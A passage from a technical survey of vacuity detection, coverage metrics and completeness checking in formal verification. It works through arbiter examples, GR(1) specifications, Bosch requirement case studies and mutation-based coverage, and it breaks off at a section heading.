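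Bustan and colleagues replace the pattern with a variable y that ranges over all sets of intervals. They use intervals rather than a proposition because a pattern matches intervals, each with a start and an end, whereas a proposition holds at points of a trace. If the property holds for every set of intervals, the pattern does not affect it, and they call the property regularly vacuous. The property is regularly vacuous in the design with ack stuck at true, because no choice of intervals can make it fail.

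Sometimes a tool finds the fault only if it replaces part of the pattern instead of the whole. For example, G((req · (not ack)* · ack) triggers grant) requires a grant one step after the first acknowledgment that follows a request. Suppose the design ignores acknowledgments, issues the grant immediately after a request and keeps it on forever. Replacing the whole pattern with an arbitrary interval makes the formula fail, because the interval could end before the first request, when there is no grant. But replacing only "(not ack)* · ack" does not make it fail, which reveals that the design ignores ack.

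Ordinary model checking for this logic needs memory polynomial in the formula's length, whereas exponential memory is enough to check regular vacuity. The problem is in EXPSPACE and is NEXPTIME-hard, which leaves only a small gap between the bounds. The difficulty comes from automata whose states must record, for each interval still open, what has to hold when it closes. There are exponentially many possible records, and a state can contain any set of them. Even decidability is not obvious, since the general logic that quantifies over sets of pairs of points on a trace is undecidable, while the one that quantifies over sets of points is decidable.

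The exponential step comes from patterns of mixed polarity, which occur under both "seq" and "triggers". Bustan and colleagues found few of these in industrial examples. One describes a clock that repeats low, low, high, high by requiring the pattern to occur once and each occurrence to trigger another. Any other pattern needs only one replacement, which is "true*" (matching every interval) under "triggers" and "false" (matching none) under "seq". Using "true*" turns the earlier example into G ack.

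Bustan and colleagues also offer two definitions for mixed polarity that reduce the complexity of the check to that of ordinary model checking. Vacuity modulo duration applies to patterns of fixed length and varies only intervals of that length. Vacuity modulo expression structure varies each event inside the pattern separately. They describe both as weaker because they count more properties as vacuous, but the additional reports can be useful. Suppose a design holds ack false for its first three steps after start-up and true ever after. It satisfies the three-step property whatever the requests do. Yet under the general definition, applied to the whole pattern, the pattern matters because G ack fails at the start. Vacuity modulo duration exposes the fault because it allows only intervals of length three, which cannot end before ack becomes true. Flaisher thought it would take more industrial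 experience to judge how useful the weaker definitions are. Another way to reduce computation, used with hardware assertions, is to check only for temporal antecedent failure, where a property's precondition never comes true.

The table compares the definitions for subformulas and patterns of mixed polarity, except for mutual vacuity, which requires a single polarity.

| Definition | What takes the place of the part | Unaffected by irrelevant changes to the model? | Cost of detection |
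|---|---|---|---|
| Structure vacuity | any set of states | no | co-NP-complete in the size of the model |
| Syntactic vacuity | any formula of the logic | no | open for linear temporal logic; co-NP-complete for CTL |
| Trace vacuity | any set of positions on each trace | yes in linear time, no in branching time | same as model checking for linear temporal logic |
| Bisimulation vacuity | any set of states in any bisimilar model | yes | EXPTIME-complete for CTL, 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*; same as model checking for passing ACTL* formulas |
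| Mutual vacuity | independent formulas for several parts | yes | at most 3ⁿ model-checking runs for n occurrences of facts |
| Regular vacuity | any set of intervals on each trace | yes | in EXPSPACE and NEXPTIME-hard, against PSPACE for model checking |

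## Vacuity in a specification with no model

All of these definitions compare a formula with a model, but often no model exists yet. In property-based design, engineers write the specification first and build the system from it. In reactive synthesis, a tool builds the system from the specification alone. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues (2008), in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, repeat a common criticism of synthesis, that it only moves the difficulty from designing a correct system to writing a correct specification.

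A specification can make one of its own rules idle before anyone has built anything. The smallest example has two requirements:

- R1: G(A → F B)
- R2: G(not A)

The pair is consistent, because any system in which A never occurs satisfies both. But R2 ensures that R1 never applies, and whoever wrote R1 presumably expected A to happen at some point. The pair still passes the usual sanity checks, because some trace satisfies it (satisfiability) and some trace violates it (non-validity).

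Such a clash is harder to see in a long document. *Vacuous Real-time Requirements* (Post, Hoenicke and Podelski, 2011) gives an example from a car. One requirement is that if a button stays pressed for more than five seconds, an assist function must not stay off for more than ten seconds. Another is that the button never stays pressed for more than three seconds, so the first requirement never takes effect. If the three-second limit is meant to apply only before start-up, adding that condition lets the first requirement take effect again.

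### Two definitions that coincide

Without a model, we can still compare a specification with altered versions of itself. Fisman and colleagues call φ inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to ∀x φ[ψ ← x] for some subformula ψ, where x may be true at any set of moments, as in trace vacuity. In "R1 and R2", replacing "F B" with x gives "G(A → x) and G(not A)". Since A never occurs, the value of x doesn't matter, so the result is equivalent to the original and "F B" has no effect.

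The other approach is to call φ inherently vacuous if every model that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues prove that this definition is equivalent to the first, even though it allows a different part of φ to be idle in each model. Suppose that no single part of φ is idle in every model that satisfies φ. Then for each part there is a model that satisfies φ and in which that part matters. Place these models side by side and treat them as one model with all their start states. Its traces are exactly the traces of the separate models, so it satisfies φ. Every part of φ matters in it, because every part matters in one of the separate models. So this model satisfies φ non-vacuously, and φ is not inherently vacuous by the second definition either.

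The proof depends on allowing a model several start states. If a model with only one start state satisfies "p or q", that state's label includes p or q, so the other disjunct is unnecessary and the model satisfies the formula vacuously. Yet "p or q" is not equivalent to p, to q or to any other strengthening of itself. In a model with two start states, one labelled only p and the other only q, both disjuncts are needed to satisfy the formula.

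The definition by mutation also gives a test. The strengthened formula always implies φ, so a tool only has to check whether φ implies the strengthened formula. It searches for a trace that satisfies φ but not φ[ψ ← x], treating x as an ordinary proposition. If no such trace exists, ψ is idle in every system. Otherwise, the trace shows a situation in which ψ matters, much like an interesting witness. Each subformula requires one satisfiability check, which needs only polynomial space.

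### What counts as a simpler specification

As in model checking, a tool has to test the occurrences of a subformula both singly and together. It can also weaken the formula, which would be pointless after a successful model-checking run because a weaker formula is bound to pass too. Without a model, weakening helps find redundant requirements, since deleting a requirement amounts to replacing it with "true". For example, "F grant and X grant" is equivalent to "X grant", so "F grant" is redundant. Hana Chockler and Ofer Strichman had already looked for such redundancy in the specification of a real hardware block. According to Fisman and colleagues, nine requirements in one set of 17 were redundant.

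A more aggressive option accepts a strengthened formula that is not equivalent to the original, as long as some system can still satisfy it. This helps in early design, when the rules may be looser than their author intended. In G(req → F(grant1 or grant2)), for instance, the option can remove either kind of grant. The author wants neither result, but seeing them may prompt the author to require both grants. This option flags too many formulas for a flag to indicate an error by itself. It flags even P1 for the arbiter, because a system could satisfy the stronger formula G F grant by issuing grants all the time.

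Fisman and colleagues consider their framework most useful for open systems, which receive inputs they do not control. A specification is realizable if some system can choose its outputs as the inputs arrive and satisfy the specification for every input sequence. Two formulas are equivalent for open systems if the same systems realize them, even if different traces satisfy them. For example, a trace can satisfy G(grant or X req), where req is an input, without a grant at some moment if a request follows at the next. But an arbiter must decide whether to grant before it sees the next input, which may contain no request, so it must always grant. "X req" is therefore redundant for open systems, although it affects which traces satisfy the formula.

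Their example of this difference does not work. The formula is "G(busy → F(grant and not busy)) or G F grant", with busy as an input. They conclude that it reduces to G F grant because no system can guarantee the first alternative alone, since busy may stay true forever. However, a system that grants whenever busy is true now or was true one step earlier satisfies the whole formula for every input, and it never grants if busy never occurs. So a tool has to compare the whole formulas and can't discard an alternative merely because no system can guarantee it alone. This comparison takes doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, as does deciding realizability. Inherent vacuity is thus about as hard to detect as the basic fault in each setting, except that replacing all occurrences under the liberal option takes exponential space when there are no inputs.

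Fisman and colleagues expect these faults to be common. One source is teamwork. Suppose one person writes G(m1 → F done) for one mode, another writes G(m2 → F done) for a second mode, and a third rule requires the system to always be in one of the two modes. Together these rules imply that "done" happens infinitely often whatever the mode, which perhaps none of the writers noticed. Inexperience is another source, since a beginner who wants an error signal to stay on forever might write G(error → (error U error)), which is true of every trace.

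Designers may have good reason to keep the two mode rules separate instead of adopting the simpler formula, because they plan to refine the rules differently or because someone may add a third mode. For synthesis, Fisman and colleagues would always choose the simpler formula, since it leads to a smaller system in less time.

### Specifications written for synthesis

Synthesis from unrestricted linear temporal logic takes doubly exponential time, so practical tools work with fragments of it. One such fragment, GR(1), allows synthesis in polynomial time (*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, 2026). A GR(1) specification is a list of assumptions about the environment and guarantees by the system. Each assumption or guarantee constrains the initial state, constrains a state and its successor, or requires a condition to hold infinitely often.

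Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, adapted the check to this fragment. They look for vacuous elements and for vacuous values in a variable's declared range, and reduce both questions to satisfiability. To test whether the other elements already imply an element, a tool checks whether a trace can satisfy all the others and violate it. If the element requires p infinitely often, a violating trace ends in a loop where p is always false, and this loop must still satisfy every other "infinitely often" element. If the permitted transitions lead to no such loop, the element is redundant.

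Maoz and Shalom compute a vacuity core to show an engineer which of several dozen elements make another one redundant. The core is a set of elements that is enough to cause the vacuity, but would not be if any of them were removed. Adding elements to a specification never removes anything it already implies, so a tool can find a core by discarding elements whose removal preserves the vacuity until no more can be discarded.

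In *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2021) reuse a lift controller from their vacuity work that shows what a core can reveal. The lift serves three floors, each with a request button. It starts on floor 1 and must not move up unless a button is on. For each floor, one guarantee requires that, infinitely often, the lift is there or nobody is calling it there. A second guarantee requires the lift to visit that floor infinitely often. The second guarantee implies the first, so the first is vacuous and its core is the second alone.

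The mistake is in the visiting rules, so deleting the vacuous request rules would not fix the specification. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift is never allowed to move up, so it can't visit floor 2 and no controller can satisfy the specification. Maoz and Shalom list all six minimal sets of guarantees that make it unrealizable, and each includes the rule about visiting floor 2 or the one about visiting floor 3. Without the visiting rules, a controller exists and the request rules are no longer vacuous. The vacuity check finds the weaker rule of each pair, but the engineer still has to decide which of the two is wrong.

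In their benchmarks, Maoz and Shalom found that vacuities were common, that their tool detected them efficiently, and that removing vacuous elements could shorten synthesis considerably. It is uncertain how far this applies to industry. The collection used for the 2021 work included 227 specifications for ten Lego robots, written by third-year undergraduates with no experience of temporal logic, and Maoz and Shalom say they do not know whether engineers would write similar ones. *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* describes a related check for assumptions that the system does not need in order to meet its guarantees, even if they do not follow from the other assumptions. Such assumptions were very common in the benchmarks, and automatically removing them reduced total synthesis time in almost all cases. It also produced controllers that work in more environments.

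The same idea helps with programs whose variables range over all integers. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2024) gives the example of a requirement that a variable eventually exceed 10,000, which the other requirements already ensure. If the tool detects this beforehand, the synthesis problem becomes simpler.

### Real-time requirements at Bosch

Engineers often write requirements with deadlines, such as the one about the car's button. Post and colleagues express each timed requirement as a forbidden sequence of phases. In the button example, the button is down for more than five seconds while the assist function is off, and the function then stays off for more than ten seconds. They simplify a requirement by removing phases from the end of the sequence or by removing the last time limit. One simpler version of the button requirement forbids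 the button to be down for more than five seconds while the function is off. A requirement is vacuous if, given the other requirements, it is equivalent to one of its simpler versions. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines vacuity for requirements on real-valued signals.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Translate each requirement into an automaton with clocks, which records how far the current run has progressed through the forbidden sequence.
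2. Combine the automata so that they run in parallel and allow only runs that satisfy every requirement.
3. For each requirement, check whether some run takes its automaton to the last stage before a violation.
4. If no run does, report that requirement as vacuous.

In the last stage of the example, the button has been down for five seconds, the function is still off, and the ten-second limit has not yet expired. No run reaches this stage, because the automaton for the other requirement never lets the button stay down for more than three seconds.

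Post and colleagues applied the algorithm to 258 requirements for ten software components from Bosch car projects, which had already gone through a thorough informal review. Eight components had no vacuous requirement, one had one, and one was too large for the model checker. The vacuous requirement was the 71st of 81 for its component. It required regeneration to start within a millisecond if the accelerator pedal was at zero and the driver was braking. The third requirement put the pedal's value "between 0 and 100", but the formal version excluded the endpoints, so the pedal could never be at zero. Including the endpoints removed the vacuity, and finding and fixing the error took about 30 minutes. A requirements engineer had reviewed the formal version without noticing the error. Post and colleagues suggest that reviewers settle ambiguities without realising it, and that nobody can keep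 more than 60 intervening requirements in mind.

One fault in nine checked components is a low rate compared with IBM's, but these requirements had already passed review. The eight clean results also depend on how Post and colleagues define "simpler". Another requirement is that the infrared lamps are on whenever an infrared test is running. It forbids only one phase, a test with the lamps off, and removing that phase leaves a requirement that nothing can satisfy. The algorithm would therefore not report this requirement as vacuous even if another requirement ruled out infrared tests. It can report a requirement with a deadline, such as the one about regeneration, because the automaton reaches an intermediate stage before the deadline expires.

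The number of requirements is a poor predictor of how much computation the check needs. The component that the model checker could not handle had only ten requirements, but its combined automaton had 2,520 states and 340,326 transitions. The automaton for the corrected component with 81 requirements had 21 states and 241 transitions, because many of the requirements rule out combinations it would otherwise have to represent. Post and colleagues expect the method to work for single software components but probably not for all the hardware and software of a car together.

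## Measuring coverage by changing the system

A vacuity check looks for written rules that never take effect, so it can't find missing ones. Once a system exists, an engineer can look for missing rules by deliberately introducing faults into the system and checking whether any property fails. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues built a metric on this idea at Intel in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999).

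Take a model M that satisfies a formula φ, a state s and a signal q. Flipping the value of q in s, and changing nothing else, produces a mutant of M. If the mutant does not satisfy φ, then φ q-covers s. The coverage of a specification is the share of states that it covers for at least one of the chosen signals. For the signal grant, the arbiter has three mutants:

| Flip grant in | Effect on the arbiter | P1 | P2 |
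|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | it grants while idle | passes | fails |
| s1 | it grants at the moment of the request, as well as after it | passes | fails |
| s2 | it never grants | fails | passes |

P1 alone covers only s2, one of the three states. The two surviving mutants reflect a gap in P1, which even an arbiter that always issues grants would satisfy. P2 covers s0 and s1, so the two properties together cover all three states. A mutant survives a set of properties only if it survives each of them, so a tool can compute coverage one property at a time and combine the results.

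A specification can have full coverage and still be incomplete, because the score depends on which changes to the system are tried. For example, P1 and P2 allow a very slow arbiter, but flipping a single label never produces one.

Hoskote and colleagues also gave an algorithm, for a subset of CTL, that is about as fast as model checking. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi pointed out in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (2001) that it does not compute exactly the set defined above. The algorithm requires the mutant to satisfy the property in the same way as the original, so a run that fulfilled an "eventually" at once must still do so at once. The result therefore depends on how the engineer writes the formula. If a formula about q is true in every system, the algorithm marks the states where q holds as covered, although no mutant can violate the formula. Hoskote and colleagues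 had argued that their set matches the intuition of coverage better than the one defined above. Jayakumar, Purandare and Somenzi extended the algorithm to more of CTL in *Dos and don'ts of CTL state coverage estimation* (2003) and drew recommendations for its use from three case studies.

### What to change

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi thought the exact definition mattered less than two distinctions that earlier work had missed. One is between state-based and logic-based changes. A state-based change affects one signal in one state s. If the signal is only an output, as grant is in the three-state model, the change affects only the label of s. If the signal is one of the stored bits that encode the state, every transition into s leads instead to the state that differs from s in that bit, and s becomes unreachable.

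A logic-based change instead fixes a stored bit at 0 or 1 everywhere in the circuit. The simplest circuit for the arbiter stores one bit, copies req into it at every step, and issues a grant whenever the bit is 1. Fixing the bit at 0 prevents all grants, which violates P1. Fixing it at 1 makes the circuit issue grants constantly, which violates P2. The specification therefore covers the bit under both changes. If a bit can be fixed without violating any property, the circuit can satisfy the specification without storing that bit.

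The other distinction is between the system and its environment. The environment chooses the inputs, so it makes no sense to ask whether the specification covers the arbiter's states for req. P1 and P2 leave a gap for req at s2, but it concerns what users may do, and no change to the arbiter could close it. For the same reason, a mutation should not remove a state that the environment can force the system to enter.

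### Every visit, one visit or some visits

Flipping a label in the model changes the state on every visit, but a fault might occur on only one of them. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, also from 2001, unwind the model into the tree of all its runs, in which each visit to a state is a separate node. They then define three kinds of coverage for a state s:

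- Structure coverage: φ fails if q flips on every visit to s.
- Node coverage: φ fails if q flips on some single visit to s.
- Tree coverage: φ fails if q flips on some set of visits to s.

In the arbiter, P1 covers s2 in all three senses. One missing grant violates P1, because the arbiter may stay idle forever afterwards. Without the loop at s0, a request arrives every third step. If a single grant is missing, the next grant still satisfies the F in P1, so s2 keeps structure coverage but loses node coverage.

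The opposite can happen too. Suppose q is true in the only state of a model, and the property is "G q or G not q". Flipping q on every visit makes q always false, which satisfies the property, but flipping it on only one visit violates the property. So neither structure coverage nor node coverage implies the other, and tree coverage includes both.

Node coverage also depends on how a run reaches the state, since a missing grant matters only if one was requested. Two states with identical futures can therefore differ in node coverage. The vacuity definitions for branching time were designed to avoid such differences between bisimilar states, but the difference is reasonable here because the states have different pasts.

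### Avoiding one run per mutant

The obvious algorithm runs the model checker on each mutant separately. For CTL, each run takes time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula, and the algorithm needs one run per state. A design with 30 stored bits can have about a billion states, and so need about a billion runs.

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi gave two faster algorithms for full CTL. The symbolic one handles all mutants at once. For each subformula, it computes the pairs (s, t) such that the subformula holds in s when q is flipped in t, rather than just the set of states in which the subformula holds. For the proposition grant, the arbiter yields (s2, s0) and (s2, s1), because the grant at s2 survives a flip elsewhere, and (s0, s0) and (s1, s1), because those flips create a grant. The algorithm then computes the pairs for "AF grant", the implication and finally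 the whole of P1. The pairs for P1 include (s0, s0) and (s0, s1) but not (s0, s2). Since s0 is the start state, P1 fails only when the flip is in s2. But a symbolic model checker needs twice as many variables to represent pairs of states.

Their other algorithm divides the states into two halves and tries to verify the formula without using the values of q in one of them. If it succeeds, the formula covers no state in that half. Otherwise it splits the half again, keeping everything it has already worked out. It treats the other half in the same way. On average, the unsolved part of the problem shrinks in proportion to the number of unknown values, so each level of splitting takes about as much work as one model-checking run. A million states need about 20 levels. This average assumes that q is equally likely to be true or false in each state. Real signals are less evenly spread (a grant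 may be false nearly all the time), and the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular design.

For linear temporal logic, Chockler and colleagues add two variables, flip and flag, to the automaton that searches for violations. At every step flip may be true or false, and flag starts as true and becomes false one step after flip is first true. When both are true, which happens at most once in a run, the automaton reads the opposite of q. If it can then reach a violation, the state where it did so has node coverage. The two variables multiply the number of states by at most four, so the computation stays within a constant factor of ordinary model checking. Structure and tree coverage take more computation because the tool must also store which state it is flipping. This doubles the number of state variables and, in the worst case, squares the number of states.

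Another method constructs an indicator for each property and signal, a formula that is true in exactly the node-covered states, so that an existing model checker can find them. The indicator needs both past and future operators, and it can be exponentially longer than the property. The two papers from 2001 prove bounds for all these algorithms but report no run times.

### Reusing one proof for many mutants

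Later model checkers rely on SAT solvers and often prove a property by finding an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains the start state, that no transition leaves, and in which the property always holds. Interpolation builds such an invariant from the SAT solver's proofs. *Coverage in interpolation-based model checking* (Chockler, Kroening and Purandare, 2010) reuses invariants and counterexamples to check mutants. If the original invariant also works for a mutant, the mutant satisfies the property and the changed part is uncovered. If a counterexample found for an earlier mutant also refutes the new one, the changed part is covered. These two checks settle most mutants, and the method computed a coverage measure with 96% accuracy in about five times the model checker's own run time.

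In *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*, Todorov, Taha and Boulanger reuse invariants in a similar way for car software. Their models are lists of equations. They compare mutation with the inductive validity core, a measure that takes less computation. A core is a minimal set of equations that is enough for the proof. One example program returns its input a1 if a1 > 0 or a2 < 0, and otherwise returns a2. The property that the output equals a1 or a2 kills 5 of 22 mutants, meaning it fails on them. Adding the property "if a1 > 0, the output is a1" brings every equation into a core, but 8 mutants survive, including one that always returns a1. Killing all 22 takes two more properties, one for a2 < 0 and one for the remaining inputs.

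The last three of these four properties together restate the program case by case. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi had already doubted whether high coverage is always desirable, because a specification should usually be more abstract than the design. For the same reason, they had criticised an earlier proposal by Katz, Geist and Grumberg, which accepts a specification only if the system is bisimilar to the most permissive system the specification allows.

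Still, a very low score can be informative. On a cruise control function of 1,250 lines, Todorov and colleagues found that the proof needed every line, but the properties killed only 39% of the mutants. Some of the surviving mutants revealed branches of if-statements that the properties did not constrain. On 22 smaller benchmarks, trying all the mutations took as long as computing an inductive validity core in 59% of cases and longer in 36%. This comparison favors mutation, which ran in parallel on six processors' cores, while the inductive validity cores were computed sequentially.

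### Changing the formula and the system together

Vacuity detection mutates the formula and coverage mutates the system, but each can help with the other. If a signal has no effect on whether a formula holds, flipping it in a state never violates the formula. So if a formula mentions a signal but no states are covered for that signal, this is a sign of vacuity. *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance* (Kupferman, Li and Seshia, 2008) studies both checks as mutations and uses orderings among the mutations to improve specifications. Replacing a subformula with "false" relies on such an ordering.

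Detecting the effects of some changes to a system requires both checks together. For example, if we delete the arbiter's transition from s0 to s1, P1 still passes, but only vacuously. Chockler and colleagues (2003) say that a property vacuity-covers a part of the system if changing that part makes the property pass vacuously, and falsity-covers it if the change makes the property fail. P1 therefore vacuity-covers the transition.

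Coverage measures from testing can be carried over to model checking. A line of code counts as covered if deleting it causes a vacuous pass. To check all the deletions together, the tool adds a variable mut to the program and replaces each line i with "if mut is not i, do line i", and the model checker chooses the value of mut at the start of the run. The same technique works for deleted branches and for latches held at their initial values.

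Ball and Kupferman applied vacuity, a concept from model checking, to testing. A test suite passes vacuously if it would also pass a stronger specification. They call the vacuity strong if no additional tests could remove it, and weak if more tests might.

In their hardware example, the specification requires an acknowledgment within two steps of every request. Three test sequences exercise every transition of the circuit, and all three pass. But the specification, written as an automaton that runs alongside the circuit, has a transition for an acknowledgment that arrives without a new request. No test can use that transition, because this circuit acknowledges only while a request is present. A designer who notices this would try a single request with no further requests after it, and find that the circuit never acknowledges it. The tests missed this bug even though they covered the whole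 circuit. Checking for unused transitions takes little computation when the automaton is deterministic, since the tool only has to mark transitions as the tests use them.

For programs, this approach looks for unused branches in the function that judges the output. In one example, a procedure should replace every 01 in a string with 21, but when it reads 00, it copies both digits and moves past them, so it misses the 01 inside 001. The input 0110100 executes all the procedure's branches and gives the right answer. But it doesn't reach the judging function's separate branch for 001, and the shortest input intended to reach that branch makes the procedure fail.

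### Mutants that ought to survive

A surviving mutant does not always indicate a missing property. An example from Todorov and colleagues joins a value and its negation with "or". Exactly one of the two is true, so replacing "or" with "exclusive or" leaves the behaviour unchanged, and no property that holds of the original can fail on the mutant. Such mutants are called equivalent, and they make a score of 100% unattainable unless someone removes them. Usually, an engineer examines the survivors and either writes a property that kills each one or justifies it as equivalent. A survivor may also reveal dead code or redundant circuitry. In a fault-tolerant circuit, which should keep working when one part breaks, survival may be what the designer wants.

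Many more surviving mutants do change the behaviour, but in ways that nobody cares about. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi suggest letting the designer declare in advance that an output doesn't matter in certain states, which is accurate but takes effort. By 2013, Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman, in *Attention-based Coverage Metrics*, considered the number of surviving mutants the main obstacle to using coverage algorithms in industry, because users who see mostly false alarms may stop reading the reports.

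They propose ranking mutants by how much attention the designer gave to the part that changed. In the most precise version, the designer gives each output a value between −1 and 1, where 1 means a fully intended "true" and 0 means "don't care". A mutation moves a value towards 0, and the tool measures how much the value of the whole formula drops. Designers don't normally supply such numbers, so two other metrics estimate attention automatically. Both assume that designers change a signal's value only for a reason, which is plausible in modern chips because each change consumes power.

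Stuttering coverage flips a signal throughout a block of consecutive states where its value stays the same. Suppose an arbiter holds each grant for three steps, and consider only P1. Flipping the grant in any one of the three states leaves it on in the other two, so P1 still holds and ordinary coverage reports three holes. Flipping the whole block can leave a request unanswered, which shows that P1 depends on the grant.

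The other metric, frequency-based coverage, applies when a mutation fixes a signal or lets it vary freely. It uses only runs in which the original signal changes at least once in every window of k steps, and it reports a hole if the property still holds on such a run after the mutation.

Either search takes one model-checking run and returns one hole at a time. Ben-David and colleagues tried stuttering coverage on a model of the PCI bus, which connects components inside a computer. One property required a transaction to start eventually after the bus grants access. The tool found a run with three transactions in which it could erase the nine-cycle middle transaction without violating the property. Ordinary coverage would have reported each of the nine cycles separately.

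However, the search for these holes is looser than the earlier definitions. It needs only one run on which the property survives the change, whereas an ordinary mutant has to pass on every run. In the three-state arbiter, the search can flip the first grant on a run with two requests. The second grant then satisfies P1 for both, so the search would report a hole at s2, which P1 covers in all three of the 2001 senses. The report is useful because it shows that P1 lets a grant come late, but it also means that the method can add alarms as well as remove them. Ben-David and colleagues left measuring how much the new metrics shorten the list of survivors to future work.

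## Checking that a set of properties is complete

P1 and P2 cover all three states of the arbiter, but they do not determine when it issues grants. Suppose that requests arrive at moments 1 and 4:

| Moment | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| req | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| grant, first version | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| grant, second version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions satisfy both properties. In the second, the grant at moment 5 answers both requests under P1, and it directly follows a request, as P2 requires.

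A set of properties is complete if it fixes every output for every sequence of inputs. Write Π(i, o) when the input sequence i and the output sequence o together satisfy all the properties. The set is complete if, for all i, o and o′:

Π(i, o) and Π(i, o′) imply o = o′

The table has two different values of o for the same i, so P1 and P2 are incomplete. The definition of completeness does not refer to a design. Mutation coverage measures whether properties detect a chosen list of changes to one design, whereas a complete set detects every change that alters an output.

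A solver can check whether a set of properties meets this definition using two copies of the outputs. The tool writes the properties once for grant and once for a second variable, grant′, with the same req in both. It then searches for a trace that satisfies both copies but where grant and grant′ differ at some moment. The set is complete if no such trace exists. Otherwise, the trace it finds shows the gap, as the table does.

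We can close the gap in the arbiter's specification by replacing P1 with the stronger P3, G(req → X grant). The value of req then determines grant one moment later. The solver still finds a difference at moment 0, because no moment precedes it and so neither P2 nor P3 constrains grant there. An arbiter that issued a stray grant when switched on would pass. Adding P4, which requires "not grant" at the first moment, makes the set complete.

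A contradictory set of properties also passes this check. If no output satisfies the properties, no two different outputs do, so the implication in the definition holds vacuously. Proving the properties on an actual design rules out such a contradiction for every input sequence the design accepts, because the design's outputs satisfy them.

### Comparing a design with everything its specification allows

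The proposal by Katz, Grumberg and Geist from 1999, which I mentioned above only for its strictness, was an early way to look for such gaps. It works as follows:

1. Prove that the design satisfies all the properties.
2. Build a tableau from the properties, which is a model that satisfies them and contains every behaviour they allow.
3. Pair the states of the design with the tableau states that match them, keeping only pairs that the two models can reach in step with each other.
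4. Report every start state, other state or transition of the tableau that has no counterpart in the design.

If there is nothing to report, the design and the tableau are bisimilar, so the specification describes the design exactly. The method also reports tableau states that match several design states, which can mean that the design is larger than necessary.

For the arbiter with P2 alone, the report would include a step from a request to a state without a grant, which P2 allows but the arbiter never takes. Adding P3 removes this step from the report. The tool would still report a state where req and grant are both true, which is the same gap as the one for req at s2. This gap is in the model of the users, but it is still useful to know about because a model whose users behave too well can hide bugs.

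Chockler and colleagues objected that the method must treat the specification as a single formula and takes time exponential in its length. It also handles only safety properties, those that a finite part of a run can violate. P1 is not a safety property, because a grant may always come later. Bormann (2009), in *Complete Functional Verification*, adds that engineers can understand the reported gaps only if they know how tableaux relate to their properties.

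### Forgotten cases

*A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (Claessen, 2007) presents an analysis that does not need the design. It looks for "forgotten cases", situations in which the properties leave some output unconstrained at some moment. *Estimating Functional Coverage in Bounded Model Checking* (Große, Kühne and Drechsler, 2007) describes how the analysis works. A tool turns the properties into a checker circuit that outputs 1 as long as they all hold. It then makes a second copy of the circuit that shares every signal with the first except the design output under analysis. Finally, it looks for a trace on which both checkers output 1 although the two versions of that design output differ at exactly one moment.

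For safety properties, this narrower search is enough to check the definition above, provided that the traces may end where they first differ. Two acceptable output sequences may differ in many places, but if we cut both off at their first difference, they differ only in their last step.

An engineer can run this analysis before a design exists, but it then can't show what the circuit would do in a forgotten case. Große and colleagues therefore, in effect, replace one of the two copies with the design. For each output, their tool adds a switch that passes on either the true value or its inverse. It assumes all the properties that mention the output, and fixes the switch to the true value at every moment before the last one that these properties constrain. If the properties are sufficient, the switch must also pass on the true value at that last moment. Otherwise the solver finds a case where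 the inverted value also satisfies the properties, and the trace shows the circuit's real value next to it.

The smallest example is a one-bit memory with the property that a written value appears at the output one step later. The trace shows the memory when nothing is written, which the property doesn't cover. On a small processor with 32 instructions, 50 such checks for seven modules revealed gaps in four of them. Three properties were added, including one for the carry bit after logical operations, which nobody had specified.

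In three modules, Große and colleagues decided that a gap was harmless and excluded the affected states. For example, the properties did not define what the program counter does after the last address, 2047. The circuit returns to 0, and the specification left it to programmers to avoid this case. The paper reports 100% coverage for the finished property set, but that score depends partly on these exclusions.

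### Chaining operations together

Comparing two copies of all outputs over whole runs is hard for a large circuit. Bormann's method splits the comparison into pieces, which is possible if engineers write their properties as operation properties. Each operation property describes one complete action of the circuit, such as a read from memory. It gives the starting state, the inputs that trigger the action, the outputs it produces and the ending state. The engineer also lists which operations may follow which. Every run should then be a chain of operations that starts with a reset.

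Four kinds of test check this. P2 and P3 are already operations of one step each, so the arbiter can illustrate them:

- The case-split test checks that after each operation, every possible input triggers some permitted next operation. In the arbiter there either is a request or there isn't, so P2 and P3 leave no case out.
- The successor test checks that the inputs so far, and what the properties prove about the circuit's internal state, settle which operation comes next. In the arbiter the current request settles it.
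- The determination test checks that each operation fixes every output during its own stretch of time, and that consecutive stretches leave no gaps. P2 and P3 each fix the grant one step later. P1 would fail here, since "eventually" doesn't fix any particular moment.
- The reset tests check that the start of the chain and the first outputs are fixed. P4 does this for the arbiter.

The tests imply completeness by induction. The reset tests show that the properties determine the first outputs. The other tests show that if two circuits satisfy the properties and have behaved identically so far, some operation applies next, it is the same in both circuits, and it produces the same outputs. Each test involves at most two consecutive operations, regardless of the length of the run, so the solver's problems stay small. The tests don't use the circuit, which is needed only when a separate tool proves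 that it satisfies the properties.

Bormann's main example, unlike the arbiter, shows why the successor test is needed. An SDRAM is a memory chip that must open a row before the row can be read or written, and the circuit between it and the processor keeps the number of the open row in a register. Suppose the property for a read from a new row omits the requirement that the register receive the new row's number. Two circuits could then satisfy every property but differ in whether they treat the next request as one for the open row, and the successor test detects this. Simulation would rarely reveal a circuit that fails to update the register, because a wrong number usually just makes the circuit reopen a row needlessly, and the data are still correct. The processor gets wrong data only if a request happens to match the wrong number.

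### The industrial record

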